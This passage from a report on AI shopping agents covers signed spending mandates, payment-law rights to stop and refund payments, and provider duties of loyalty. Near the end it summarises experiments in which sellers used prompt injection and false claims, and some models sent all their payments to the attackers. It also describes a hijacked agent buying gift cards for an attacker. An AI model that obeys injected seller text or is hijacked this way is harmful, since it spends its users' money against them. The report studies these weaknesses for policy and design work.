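Mastercard and Google introduced another system of signed limits, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which shoppers, sellers and card issuers can all rely on. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't require it. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), AP2 defines how companies express and share a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent defines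 how they prove it.

According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the proof has three layers. A credential provider, such as the user's bank, links the user's card to a key on their device for about a year. The user then uses that key to sign limits that name the agent's key. The agent signs the details of each purchase in two documents, one for the card network and one for the shop, which are valid for about five minutes. Anyone checking a payment can trace the signatures from the agent back through the user to the credential provider. Unlike under AP2, an agent provider can't sign in the user's place.

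The user's limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. If that period starts when the user signs, the household can't authorise its agent for 90 days in one sitting and would have to sign again every month. Signing again would take little effort and give someone a regular reason to check what the agent has been buying. AP2 sets no such maximum but recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job. The sample mandates in its documentation last an hour.

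Mastercard says software can enforce limits on amounts, payees and merchants, but a product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. For example, if the user asks for fragrance-free detergent, a description in the signed record wouldn't stop the agent from buying a scented one. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, also lists budgets and recurrence among Verifiable Intent's limits. Software can enforce these two limits only if it has a record of earlier payments.

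### EMVCo's shared record

A signed mandate can't show how much of the budget remains. It reads the same on day 29, after the agent has spent $595, as it did when the user signed it on day 1. A single wallet that handles every payment can keep a running total, but if the household lets its agent use cards from two banks, each bank may see only part of the spending.

EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications behind chip cards, has proposed Intent Services to deal with this. Companies involved in a payment could register what the user authorised, look it up before approving a purchase and update the record afterwards. The proposal is meant particularly for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. One more purchase could take the agent over the limit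 even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agentic payments, says the service would complement the signatures in systems like Verifiable Intent. The signatures would establish what the user allowed, and the shared record would show how much of it the agent had used.

A shared record also has drawbacks. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that each company needs, so a shop can confirm that it is on the household's list without learning the names of the other two. Whoever ran an intent service could learn much more about the household. The service would also have to respond in time for each purchase. If it were down, banks would have to refuse the agent's orders or accept them without knowing the total.

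### What no number can express

AP2's designers say that, even when an agent chooses badly, "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". The financial claim is reasonable if the wallet keeps an accurate total, but the claim about logical impacts is too strong. A $6 jar of peanut butter fits easily within a $600 budget, but it could be dangerous in a home where someone has a severe peanut allergy.

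Racioppi writes that constraints "bound authority, not judgment", so the limits don't distinguish a good purchase from a bad one of the same price.

AP2 defines only two checkout limits, one for the shops and one for the items. It has no limit on the delivery address or on purchases that start recurring charges. A hijacked agent could therefore spend the household's $600 on gift cards, if one of the shops sells them, and have them sent to the attacker. Unlike an instruction such as "Don't waste money," a rule against new delivery addresses would be easy to check, and so would a ban on recurring charges if shops had to label them.

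Limits may also raise the price, because a shop that knows an agent can spend $150 has less reason to charge $110. Under AP2, the wallet and the payment processor receive the payment limits, while the shop receives the checkout mandates, so a shop with a separate processor needn't learn the limit. But a deceived agent could still reveal it while asking for a discount.

The user can still ask to review purchases that numeric limits don't cover well. In Racioppi's system, each permission in a mandate includes an instruction to proceed automatically, ask a person or refuse. The household could let grocery orders through and require approval for any purchase that renews. This is the threshold approach with the threshold written into the signed mandate, so that the agent can't decide for itself when to ask.

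### What people can use so far

The spending cap and retailer restrictions on Mastercard's virtual card are simple, and they are the closest of these controls to everyday use. They give the household much of the protection it wants without the full set of mandates in AP2.

The more elaborate systems still exist mostly as specifications. Stripe's guide labels its shared payment tokens a private preview, and the interval after which the limit resets appears in the Ruby library but not on the reference page for creating tokens. Verifiable Intent was at draft version 0.1 in the spring. Fourez said in March that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its agent payment system, in the coming months.

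Google has published working code for AP2, but the sample agents use mock payment providers, so no money moves. In the documentation, Google expects people to delegate purchases to agents "in the near future". Google and Mastercard have since handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are to turn them into common standards.

EMVCo is at an earlier stage. It published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. Two days after the deadline, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development. No bank or shop has to adopt it.

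Racioppi's system is also under construction and has no results yet. One planned test would measure how many of the permissions organisations want to give their agents fit into the system's fixed set of rules. A similar test with households would show how often people can express what they want from a shopping agent as limits a wallet can check.

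## Legal rights to stop, refund and be warned

Signed limits help only if the user sets sensible ones. Many people will accept whatever limits the setup screen suggests, and some will give an agent a card number with no limits. Payment law still gives these people some protection because it attaches rights to the account, though those rights differ by country and payment method.

### Protection for people who set nothing up

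A user who has never opened the agent's settings has these rights and can stop a payment as easily as one who set careful limits. Users exercise the rights at their bank, which holds the money, so a seller can't keep charging them by making cancellation difficult.

Account rights can also cover payments that a signed mandate does not, such as renewals of the household's delivery membership, because the bank sees every charge to the account. People can ask for a refund once they notice a problem, even if they did not predict it when they set their limits.

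Clifford Chance records that participants at the June roundtable largely dismissed disclosure as a protection because people don't meaningfully read or understand it. They preferred to build protection into regulation, and pointed to Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their argument is also a reason not to rely on signed limits alone, since users have to read the mandate too.

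But lawmakers designed most of these rights for bills that a known company collects on a schedule, so whether they protect the household depends on how closely its agent's purchases resemble those bills.

### The United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Section 1005.10 gives consumers extra rights over preauthorized transfers, which the regulation defines as transfers "authorized in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals".

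*Preauthorized transfers*, the eCFR's online text of the rule, requires the consumer to sign an authorisation for these transfers or authenticate it in a similar way. Whoever obtains the authorisation must give the consumer a copy. If a payment will differ from the previous one or from the agreed amount, the payee or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days ahead.

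Consumers can be offered the option to receive notices only for payments outside a chosen range. A gas customer who chose $40 to $120, for example, would get no notice of a bill within that range. The range does not cap spending, because a $200 bill would only trigger a notice, and the payment would go through unless the customer acted.

A consumer can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. A phone call is enough, although the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days. The consumer doesn't have to contact the seller. *Reg E Stop Payment on Recurring Debit Card*, a BankersOnline guide for bank staff, explains that recurring debit card payments are covered too. Banks that can't block these charges themselves may use a third party, as long as the money doesn't leave the account, according to the official interpretation by the CFPB,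 the American consumer finance regulator.

A consumer can also end the whole authorisation instead of stopping one payment. Once the bank knows that the authorisation is no longer valid, it must block all future payments for that payee's debit, according to the official commentary quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg E*.

The right to a warning is weaker, because the bank hasn't broken the rule if the payee fails to send the notice. A consumer who received no notice has to take it up with the payee.

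Section 1005.10 doesn't cover credit cards. Regulation Z, which does, has no equivalent rules on signed authorisation, 10-day notices or stop orders. A credit card issuer may agree to block a seller, but Regulation E doesn't oblige it to. Under the CFPB interpretation, a seller that mistook a debit card for a credit card must get a signed authorisation as soon as reasonably possible or stop charging the card.

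Credit cardholders can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 guide by the law firm Goodwin. An American household therefore has a better chance of recovering money for the wrong groceries if it pays by credit card, although paying by debit card gives it a firmer right to stop the $15 membership.

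### The European Union

The EU's current rules come mainly from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). A payer can consent to a single payment or to a series. They can withdraw consent to a series at any time, and later payments in it then count as unauthorised. For a direct debit, the payer normally has until the end of the business day before the agreed collection date to stop it. Unlike the American right to stop a payment, the right to withdraw consent applies even if the payments don't recur at regular intervals.

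PSD2 also gives payers a conditional right to a refund for payments initiated by or through the payee, which can include card payments. The payer must show that the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and that the payment was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. They must request the refund within eight weeks of the debit.

Payers have a stronger right with direct debits in euros under the core consumer scheme of SEPA, the Single Euro Payments Area. They can reclaim a collection within eight weeks without giving a reason. The payee must normally announce each collection 14 days ahead, though the two sides can agree on a shorter period. A mandate also lapses if the payee collects nothing for 36 months. This removes old, unused permissions but doesn't end a forgotten subscription, because each monthly charge restarts the 36-month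 period.

Since 2014, consumers in the euro area have also been able to set direct debit limits at their bank. They can cap the amount or frequency of collections, block particular payees, or allow only payees on a list. These limits are close to the ones the household wants for its agent. The bank enforces them, but they don't apply to card payments.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2, but it isn't law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* by the payments writer Berryman (2026). The European Parliament still has to vote, and the chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended.

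The regulation will apply directly in every member state, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Its measures take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the regulation is published in early 2027, its measures would start to apply in the second half of 2028.

The original proposal for the regulation aimed to treat refunds for card payments started by the seller like refunds for direct debits, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *PSD3 MRC Advocacy Discussion Paper August 2024* (2024), a briefing from a trade body for online sellers. That would help with charges such as the household's membership. According to the same paper, the proposal also called for a low default spending limit on cards, which would protect people who never set one.

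### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the rights depend heavily on the payment method. Direct debits are covered by the Direct Debit Guarantee, which every participating bank and building society offers. Businesses must normally give 10 working days' notice of any change to a payment. If the business or the bank makes an error, the bank must give the customer a full and immediate refund. Customers can cancel at any time by contacting the bank. If they receive a refund they weren't entitled to, they must repay it when the business asks.

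The Guarantee doesn't cover repeat card charges under continuous payment authorities. Customers have had a legal right to cancel these through their card issuer since November 2009, but banks often wrongly told them that only the seller could cancel. Some sellers kept charging. In June 2013 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced that the largest banks had agreed to cancel on request and to review past complaints going back to 2009.

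For more than three years, many people had a right that their own bank told them didn't exist. AI agents could easily bring this problem back. A customer who asks their bank to stop an agent's purchases may be told to contact the agent's provider, which may send them to the shop.

Continuous payment authorities also lacked any limit that customers could rely on. Some payday lenders tried to charge a borrower's card repeatedly, hoping to collect just after wages arrived. In 2014 the FCA required these lenders to stop using the authority for a loan after two failed attempts, unless the borrower agreed to let them continue after refinancing.

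A customer who consents to variable recurring payments, which move money directly between bank accounts, approves a maximum for each payment and a maximum total for a period such as a month, and can set an end date. The bank checks each payment against these limits. The customer can withdraw consent through the app that starts the payments or through the bank. Britain's largest banks first had to offer the system in 2022 for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has since worked on extending it to payments to businesses.

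Under the technical standard, the consent specifies whether each period runs from the day the customer signed or follows the calendar, which addresses the household's confusion over what "month" means. With calendar months, the standard reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left. An authority that starts on 20 January would allow about $232 in January instead of $600, and the most the agent could spend over 90 days would fall from $2,400 to about $2,032.

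The refund rights are weaker than for direct debits. The Direct Debit Guarantee doesn't apply, and if the payment was authorised and reached the right account, the customer generally has to settle a complaint about the purchase with the seller.

### India

In India, customers can authorize recurring payments in advance and receive a warning before most of them. Under the e-mandate rules of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, a customer registers a recurring payment with an extra security check, such as a one-time passcode. If the amount will vary, the customer sets a maximum.

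The customer normally receives a notice at least 24 hours before each charge, naming the seller and the amount. They can decline that charge or cancel the whole mandate. If they do nothing, the payment goes through unless it is above a threshold, in which case the customer must first pass another security check.

The central bank raised the general threshold to ₹15,000 in 2022, close to the household's $150 cap. In 2023 it set a threshold of ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The threshold works much like the household's rule that its agent asks only about purchases above $100, except that people still get a warning and a day to object to payments below the threshold.

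### The regimes compared

| Regime | Grant | Limit | Notice | Revocation | Refund of authorised payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank account or debit card | Signed or similarly authenticated, with a copy | None required | 10 days if the amount varies, or only outside a chosen range | Through the bank, three business days ahead | No general right |
| US credit card | No special form under Regulation Z | None required beyond the credit limit | No equivalent rule | No equivalent right through the bank | Disputes over goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
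| EU SEPA direct debit | Mandate given to the payee | Payer can cap amounts and frequency or restrict payees | 14 days unless agreed otherwise | Normally until the business day before; lapses after 36 months without use | Within eight weeks, no reason needed |
| UK direct debit | Instruction given to the payee | None required | Normally 10 working days before a change | Through the bank at any time | Full and immediate if there was an error |
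| UK continuous payment authority | Agreement with the seller | None required in general | Depends on the agreement | Through the card issuer or the seller | Within eight weeks if the amount was unspecified and unexpectedly high |
| UK variable recurring payment | Approved at the bank | Per payment and per period | No general advance notice | Through the bank or the app | No general right |
| India e-mandate | Extra security check | Maximum for varying amounts, with a new check above a threshold | Normally 24 hours | At any time; single payments can be declined | No general right |

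### The household's agent under American law

The household's agent places 27 grocery orders in 90 days. If it orders whenever supplies run low, the payments hardly "recur at substantially regular intervals", so they probably aren't preauthorized transfers, even though the household authorised them in advance.

Another reason for doubt is that payments the consumer must act to initiate each month aren't preauthorized, according to *Preauthorized Transfers*, a guide from the trade body America's Credit Unions. If the law treats the agent's initiation of each grocery payment as the household's own act, the payments look like bills that a customer pays online every month. If it doesn't, the orders still have no regular interval. Either way, the household loses the signed authorisation, the 10-day notice and the right to stop a payment through the bank.

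These rights are more likely to cover an agent that shops every Saturday, but they would be awkward to use. Nobody can send 10 days' notice of the amount if the agent fills the basket on the morning of the purchase. A stop order might work for next Saturday's purchase, but not for an extra one the agent makes on Tuesday.

The $15 membership easily fits the definition if the household pays by debit card. It accounts for only $45 of the $1,505 the household spends over 90 days, so the rights in section 1005.10 would cover about 3% of that spending.

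The shop may also have trouble showing that it obtained a proper authorisation, because Regulation E requires the consumer to sign or authenticate one, and here the agent clicked to accept the membership. The shop could argue that the agent had the household's permission to accept. The household could reply that it signed up for groceries, not a recurring charge. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, and both arguments seem plausible.

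With a credit card, the household could dispute an order that arrived with the wrong items. The $140 garden chair is harder to dispute because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some consumers who simply regret a purchase to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery.

### The household's agent under European law

A household in Lyon would have a better right to end the agent's authority, because PSD2 lets it withdraw consent to a series of payments even if they are irregular. The bank would have to identify which payments belong to the series, which is easy if the agent has its own payment token but hard if it shares a card with the family.

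The agent's purchases fit less well into Europe's rules for payments that a seller starts. The EU generally requires strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on the user's own phone, for online payments, but sellers can charge without it when they start the payment themselves under an earlier mandate.

Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that an agent's purchase doesn't qualify as a "merchant-initiated transaction" (MIT) under the Council's text of the new regulation, because the customer triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something. The text also requires a mandate from the payer to the payee, whereas the household gave its mandate to the agent. The three shops could use MITs if the household gave each of them a standing mandate, but the shops would then be starting the payments themselves.

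Berryman's point about the mandate applies both to his example, a customer who says "buy me this", and to the harder case of an agent that decides by itself to order detergent. PSD2 doesn't define merchant-initiated transactions, so the current position is less certain. Unless another exemption applies, the household may have to authenticate each order, which brings back the approvals it wanted to avoid. The existing rules exempt some small payments and payments to sellers on a list of trusted payees, so the household could add its three shops if its bank offers such lists.

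The unconditional eight-week refund covers the groceries only if the shops collect the money by direct debit. If the agent pays by card, the household has to rely on the conditional refund, which depends on whose authorisation counts. The household signed for a range of $0 to $150, but the agent later signed for exactly $140. If the agent's signature counts as the payer's authorisation, the exact amount was known and the household gets no refund.

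If the household's signature counts, the household still has to show that $140 was unexpectedly high. It could point to its usual $40 orders, but the bank could respond that the household signed a $150 cap. A high cap could therefore weaken a refund claim as well as increase the largest authorised loss.

The new regulation may make this harder. Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a bank's contract may remove the refund right where the payer is already protected, for example by having given permission directly to the payment provider. A bank that runs the household's wallet could argue that the signed mandate counts as such permission. If that argument succeeded, the household would lose this refund right by using a safer way to grant authority, but it would keep its rights over unauthorised payments.

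The same text excludes some payments made through a commercial agent who acts for only the buyer or only the seller and has real scope to negotiate or conclude the sale. If an AI agent's provider took the household's money and paid the shops itself, it might try to claim this exclusion for the payments to the shops. The claim would be easier to argue the more freedom the AI agent had.

### The household's agent in Britain and India

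In Britain, the household could cancel the membership through its card issuer, because the shop charges the card under a continuous payment authority. The agent's own card orders don't give the shop that authority, but the household can still withdraw its consent to later payments, because the PSD2 rule that allows this stayed in British law after Brexit.

Variable recurring payments suit the agent better. The bank could enforce the $150 cap, the $600 monthly limit and the 90-day expiry, so the household wouldn't have to trust the agent to follow them. But a consent that names one payee covers only one shop, and three separate consents wouldn't share a total, which is also a problem with Stripe's tokens.

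The agent's provider may also need a licence. According to Clifford Chance, some participants at the June roundtable argued that initiating a payment is a regulated activity, although choosing a product isn't. On that view, the provider would have to be regulated as a payment initiator or work through a company that is. The household would then have a regulated firm to complain to, but not a Direct Debit Guarantee.

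India's e-mandates would work well for the membership because the user would get a notice before every renewal. They don't suit irregular grocery orders. Even if a shop could register these orders, the 24-hour notice would delay each one by a day.

The Reserve Bank faced a similar problem with road-toll and transit balances, which are topped up automatically when they run low. In 2024 it allowed e-mandates for these top-ups and dropped the 24-hour notice, because the payments have no fixed schedule. The exception means drivers don't have to wait a day at a toll booth, but it also removes the warning for the payments whose timing is hardest to predict. With a toll account, at least, the payee and purpose are always the same.

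### Cost, refund abuse and friction

Extending these rights to agents would cost money. The Council's text warns that refunding every fraudulent payment, including ones the customer authorised, would be very costly for payment providers and might make customers less careful. Similarly, if banks refunded every bad purchase an agent made, households would have little reason to set a sensible budget, and the agent's provider would have little reason to improve it.

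The eight-week SEPA refund shows that a generous right can work, but it suits utility bills better than groceries. The refund doesn't cancel the debt, so a household that reclaims the price of its groceries still owes the shop. A utility can add the unpaid amount to the next bill or cut off the service, but a shop is unlikely to chase a stranger for $40. If enough people kept the groceries and reclaimed the money, shops would raise prices or refuse orders from agents.

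Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in an American credit card dispute, and that a merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A refund right for agent purchases would be fairer if it covered unused goods that the customer returns, or amounts far above the usual order, rather than everything the customer regrets.

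Banks object that they would pay for technology companies' mistakes. Participants at the June roundtable feared that the compliance burden would fall on banks because regulators can reach them more easily. The customer can still have a simple right against the bank, and the bank can then recover the money from whoever caused the loss. The Council's text would let payment providers seek compensation from hosting companies that become liable for scam content, and lawmakers could apply the same idea to agent providers.

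The friction caused by warnings is harder to avoid. A 10-day notice would make a grocery agent useless, and even a short warning before each of the 29 purchases would soon annoy the user. When India's e-mandate rules took full effect in October 2021, many recurring payments failed because banks and sellers weren't ready.

Warnings needn't cover every purchase. Regulation E already lets people ask for notice only of payments outside a chosen range. With a range of $0 to $100, the household would be warned about only four purchases in 90 days. Sending each warning an hour ahead would delay those purchases only slightly. It would still protect only people who read it in time, unless the payment stopped when they didn't reply, as it does in India above the threshold.

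The right to stop future payments is the easiest to extend, because it doesn't require anyone to refund groceries that people have eaten or slow down a purchase the household wants. Lawmakers could apply it to any payment made without the account holder's approval at the time, regardless of who starts the payment or whether it is regular. In the United States, this would extend the right to payments that don't recur at "substantially regular intervals". Britain may have an early chance to write such a rule, since the FCA plans a framework for agentic finance that will cover delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

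## Leaving the choice to an agent bound to act in the user's interest

The remaining option is to let the agent use its judgement and hold whoever runs it to a duty to act in the user's interest. Even a perfect right to stop payments wouldn't make the household's agent choose the right groceries. Neither would signed limits, which fix how much the agent may spend but not what the money is for.

### The case for broad delegation

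People already delegate to one another this way. Someone who gives a neighbour $150 to do the shopping doesn't list everything the neighbour mustn't buy, because the neighbour knows what the money is for. The household could add a rule against garden chairs to its mandate, but the agent might then buy a parasol. Requiring approval for each purchase would let the user stop that, but the user would have to review 29 purchases in 90 days.

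The case is strongest for choices that people find tedious. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* predicts that delegation will spread fastest in chores such as insurance renewals, switching utility suppliers and regular grocery shopping. To approve an insurance policy sensibly, the user would have to compare the exclusions in several policies, which is the work they wanted to hand over. A cap on the premium doesn't help much, because the cheapest policy may not pay out. An agent with discretion could also do things that no cap can require, such as cancelling the $15 delivery membership once it saves less than $15 a month in fees.

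But Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which only 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. The British bank NatWest writes in its *agentic payments report* that customers see the benefit of delegation, "but not at the expense of control".

### Wagman's argument

Eight days after ChatGPT Wallet launched, Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, published *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* Wagman (2026) predicts that OpenAI's rule that users must approve every purchase won't last, and thinks it shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval each time is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". But once people approve an instruction instead of each payment, payment systems can no longer assume that a person chose each purchase at the moment of payment.

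Wagman argues that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgment. Her example is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so existing dispute procedures don't clearly settle who should bear the loss.

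She makes three proposals:

- Mandates should record intent as well as limits. They would include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept or reject, and the conditions in which the agent must ask, such as before buying anything non-refundable. Merchants' agents, payment providers and any later arbiter should be able to check the relevant parts without seeing the user's private instructions.
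- The industry needs a liability framework, agreed in advance, for cases where an agent stays within its spending authority but goes against its mandate.
- Consumer agents need a duty of loyalty. Enforceable standards would cover whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence, and outsiders could verify that it complied with the mandate.

In the holiday example, little new is needed to prevent the flights for the wrong weekend. A signed limit on travel dates would have ruled them out, and so would the rule about non-refundable purchases. The hotel is harder because nobody can check a booking against a request as vague as "near the beach", by which the family may have meant a ten-minute walk or a short drive.

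A loyal agent can still misread a calendar, so a duty of loyalty wouldn't have prevented any of the three mistakes unless somebody had paid the provider to let them happen.

### What loyalty requires of people

In American and English law, a broker or buyer who acts for a client generally may not secretly profit from the job. If a buyer takes a $500 commission from the seller of a $10,000 painting, they must normally hand it to the client, even if the painting was worth the price. The client doesn't have to prove a loss. The buyer may keep the commission only if the client knew about it and agreed.

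The buyer must also obey lawful instructions. If the client named three shops, the buyer can't go to a fourth because it looks cheaper. The buyer must account for the money by keeping records of what they received and spent. They must also act with reasonable care and skill, a duty that an honest but incompetent buyer breaches. Strictly speaking, these three duties are separate from loyalty, which covers conflicts of interest.

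Wagman points to financial regulation as a precedent, since it requires brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts of interest and act in the client's best interest.

### Who owes the duty when the agent is software

Software can't owe these duties, so they have to fall on a person or a company. Existing US law gives no way to hold an AI agent legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees this lack of legal responsibility, more than agents' ability to move money, as the real problem with agent wallets.

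The agent provider is the obvious candidate to owe the duty to act in the user's interest, because it chooses the model, writes the agent's standing instructions and makes any deals with merchants. A bank or wallet provider could owe a narrower duty to check that purchases stay within the user's limits, but it sees too little of the shopping to be held responsible for the agent's choice.

Responsibility is less clear when a small shopping app rents its model from a larger company. If the model tends to pick whatever comes first on a page, the app's provider has no secret commission to disclose, and the model's developer may have no contract with the user. It would still make sense for the app's provider to owe the duty, because the user dealt with it and it can test the model before offering it.

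A shop's own agent can't be loyal to the customer in the same way. Amazon's shopping assistant works only within Amazon, as Mastercard notes, so it is a poor judge of whether to buy elsewhere. Human shop assistants have the same limitation, but few customers mind because they know the shop pays them. The danger is that people will mistake a shop's agent for an independent one.

Providers could also try to disclaim the duty in their terms of service. Since hardly anyone reads those, lawmakers would probably have to make at least the ban on secret commissions impossible to waive.

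### How merchants' money could tilt the choice

OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that business models change. Once merchants pay the provider through fees, placement or advertising, the agent has a conflict of interest that its user can't see.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical study of AI shopping, defines an agent that doesn't have this conflict. A "consumer-aligned" AI ranks products by what they are worth to the consumer and what they cost, not by platform revenue, clicks or conversion rates.

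Paid placement violates this definition. Suppose two of the household's shops sell the same detergent for $16 and $18, and the more expensive shop pays the provider $1 per sale. If that payment makes the agent choose the more expensive shop, the household pays $2 more so that the provider earns $1. A human buyer who did this in secret would have to hand the dollar over to the household.

A uniform merchant fee creates a weaker conflict of interest. If every shop pays 3%, the provider earns 54 cents on the $18 bottle, 48 cents on the $16 bottle, and nothing if the agent concludes that the household has enough detergent. Charging the user a flat monthly fee avoids most of this conflict.

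The household's limits wouldn't reveal the tilt. If the tilt added 10% to the $440 of routine monthly orders, the household would lose $44 a month, or $132 over 90 days, and its spending in an ordinary month would still be well below the $600 budget.

Two experiments with e-books suggest that an AI assistant can steer people toward sponsored products. In the preregistered experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants chose a book from a real catalogue using an AI assistant or a search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose these books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when they had only traditional search placement.

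The harm is less certain. When participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, there was no significant difference between the groups, so the steered readers may have been about as happy with their books. But this assistant still had to persuade a person, and an agent with standing authority can buy without doing that.

### How well agents chose in 2025

A provider with no conflicts of interest still has to build an agent that chooses well. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how much each affected the choice.

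The newest models at the time followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand almost perfectly. They did worse when they had to detect a small advantage without being told what to look for. When one product had a slightly higher rating than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

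Labels mattered too. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chosen with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price increase that "Overall Pick" would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that gives each product a score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the model adds 1.060 to the score if the product has the "Overall Pick" label and subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. The label therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of *e*^(1.060/1.623), or about 1.92. A bottle of detergent with the label would score the same at almost $31 as it would at $16 without the label.

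Encouragingly, the agents penalised advertisements. But they gave a lot of weight to the shop's own endorsement, which may reflect quality or may just favour products that earn the shop more. For detergent, any endorsement is very unlikely to be worth paying double the price.

Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of cases the change had no significant effect, but the largest gain was 23.6 percentage points of market share. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A household's agent could similarly start buying different brands after an update, with no change to its mandate.

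Microsoft's researchers studied a whole market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all with AI agents. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, asked questions, compared offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, paying $18 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores 22. Paying $15 at one without it scores −15, although a spending limit would favour the cheaper meal.

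When the agents were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business gained far more from replying quickly than from offering a better deal.

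Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with false claims or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the businesses that used it.

Bansal and colleagues instructed every customer's agent to get the customer the best result, and nobody paid an agent to do otherwise. The losses came from mistakes, so a ban on secret commissions wouldn't have prevented them. A duty of care might prevent such losses if it gave providers a reason to test for these mistakes and fix them.

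### What sellers' wording is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured in money how much a seller's wording can influence an AI model's choice. Models were shown two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, but one description had an extra sentence, such as a claim that the product was popular. The researchers then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures what the sentence is worth to the seller.

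Over 113,472 trials, this revealed differences that simpler tests miss. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increases they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Paying extra can be reasonable, since a true claim about sales gives the buyer information about the product. But one of the largest effects came from stating the same return rate in a more flattering way, which shouldn't be worth any extra money. The models also tended to choose whichever product came first, so the platform that sets the order can influence what they buy.

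The experiment is recent, but many of the models it tested are older. The researchers ran the full set of tests on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The best models of late 2026 may be much harder to sway, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the adversarial tasks in *Agent Money Benchmark* suggests. But a model that recognises every scam could still pay $5 too much for a bestseller.

Agents may also be too willing to buy. Buecheler and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which the models tended to make more purchases than the people had. A good buyer sometimes buys nothing, as Operator should have done when Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs.

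### The banks' warning

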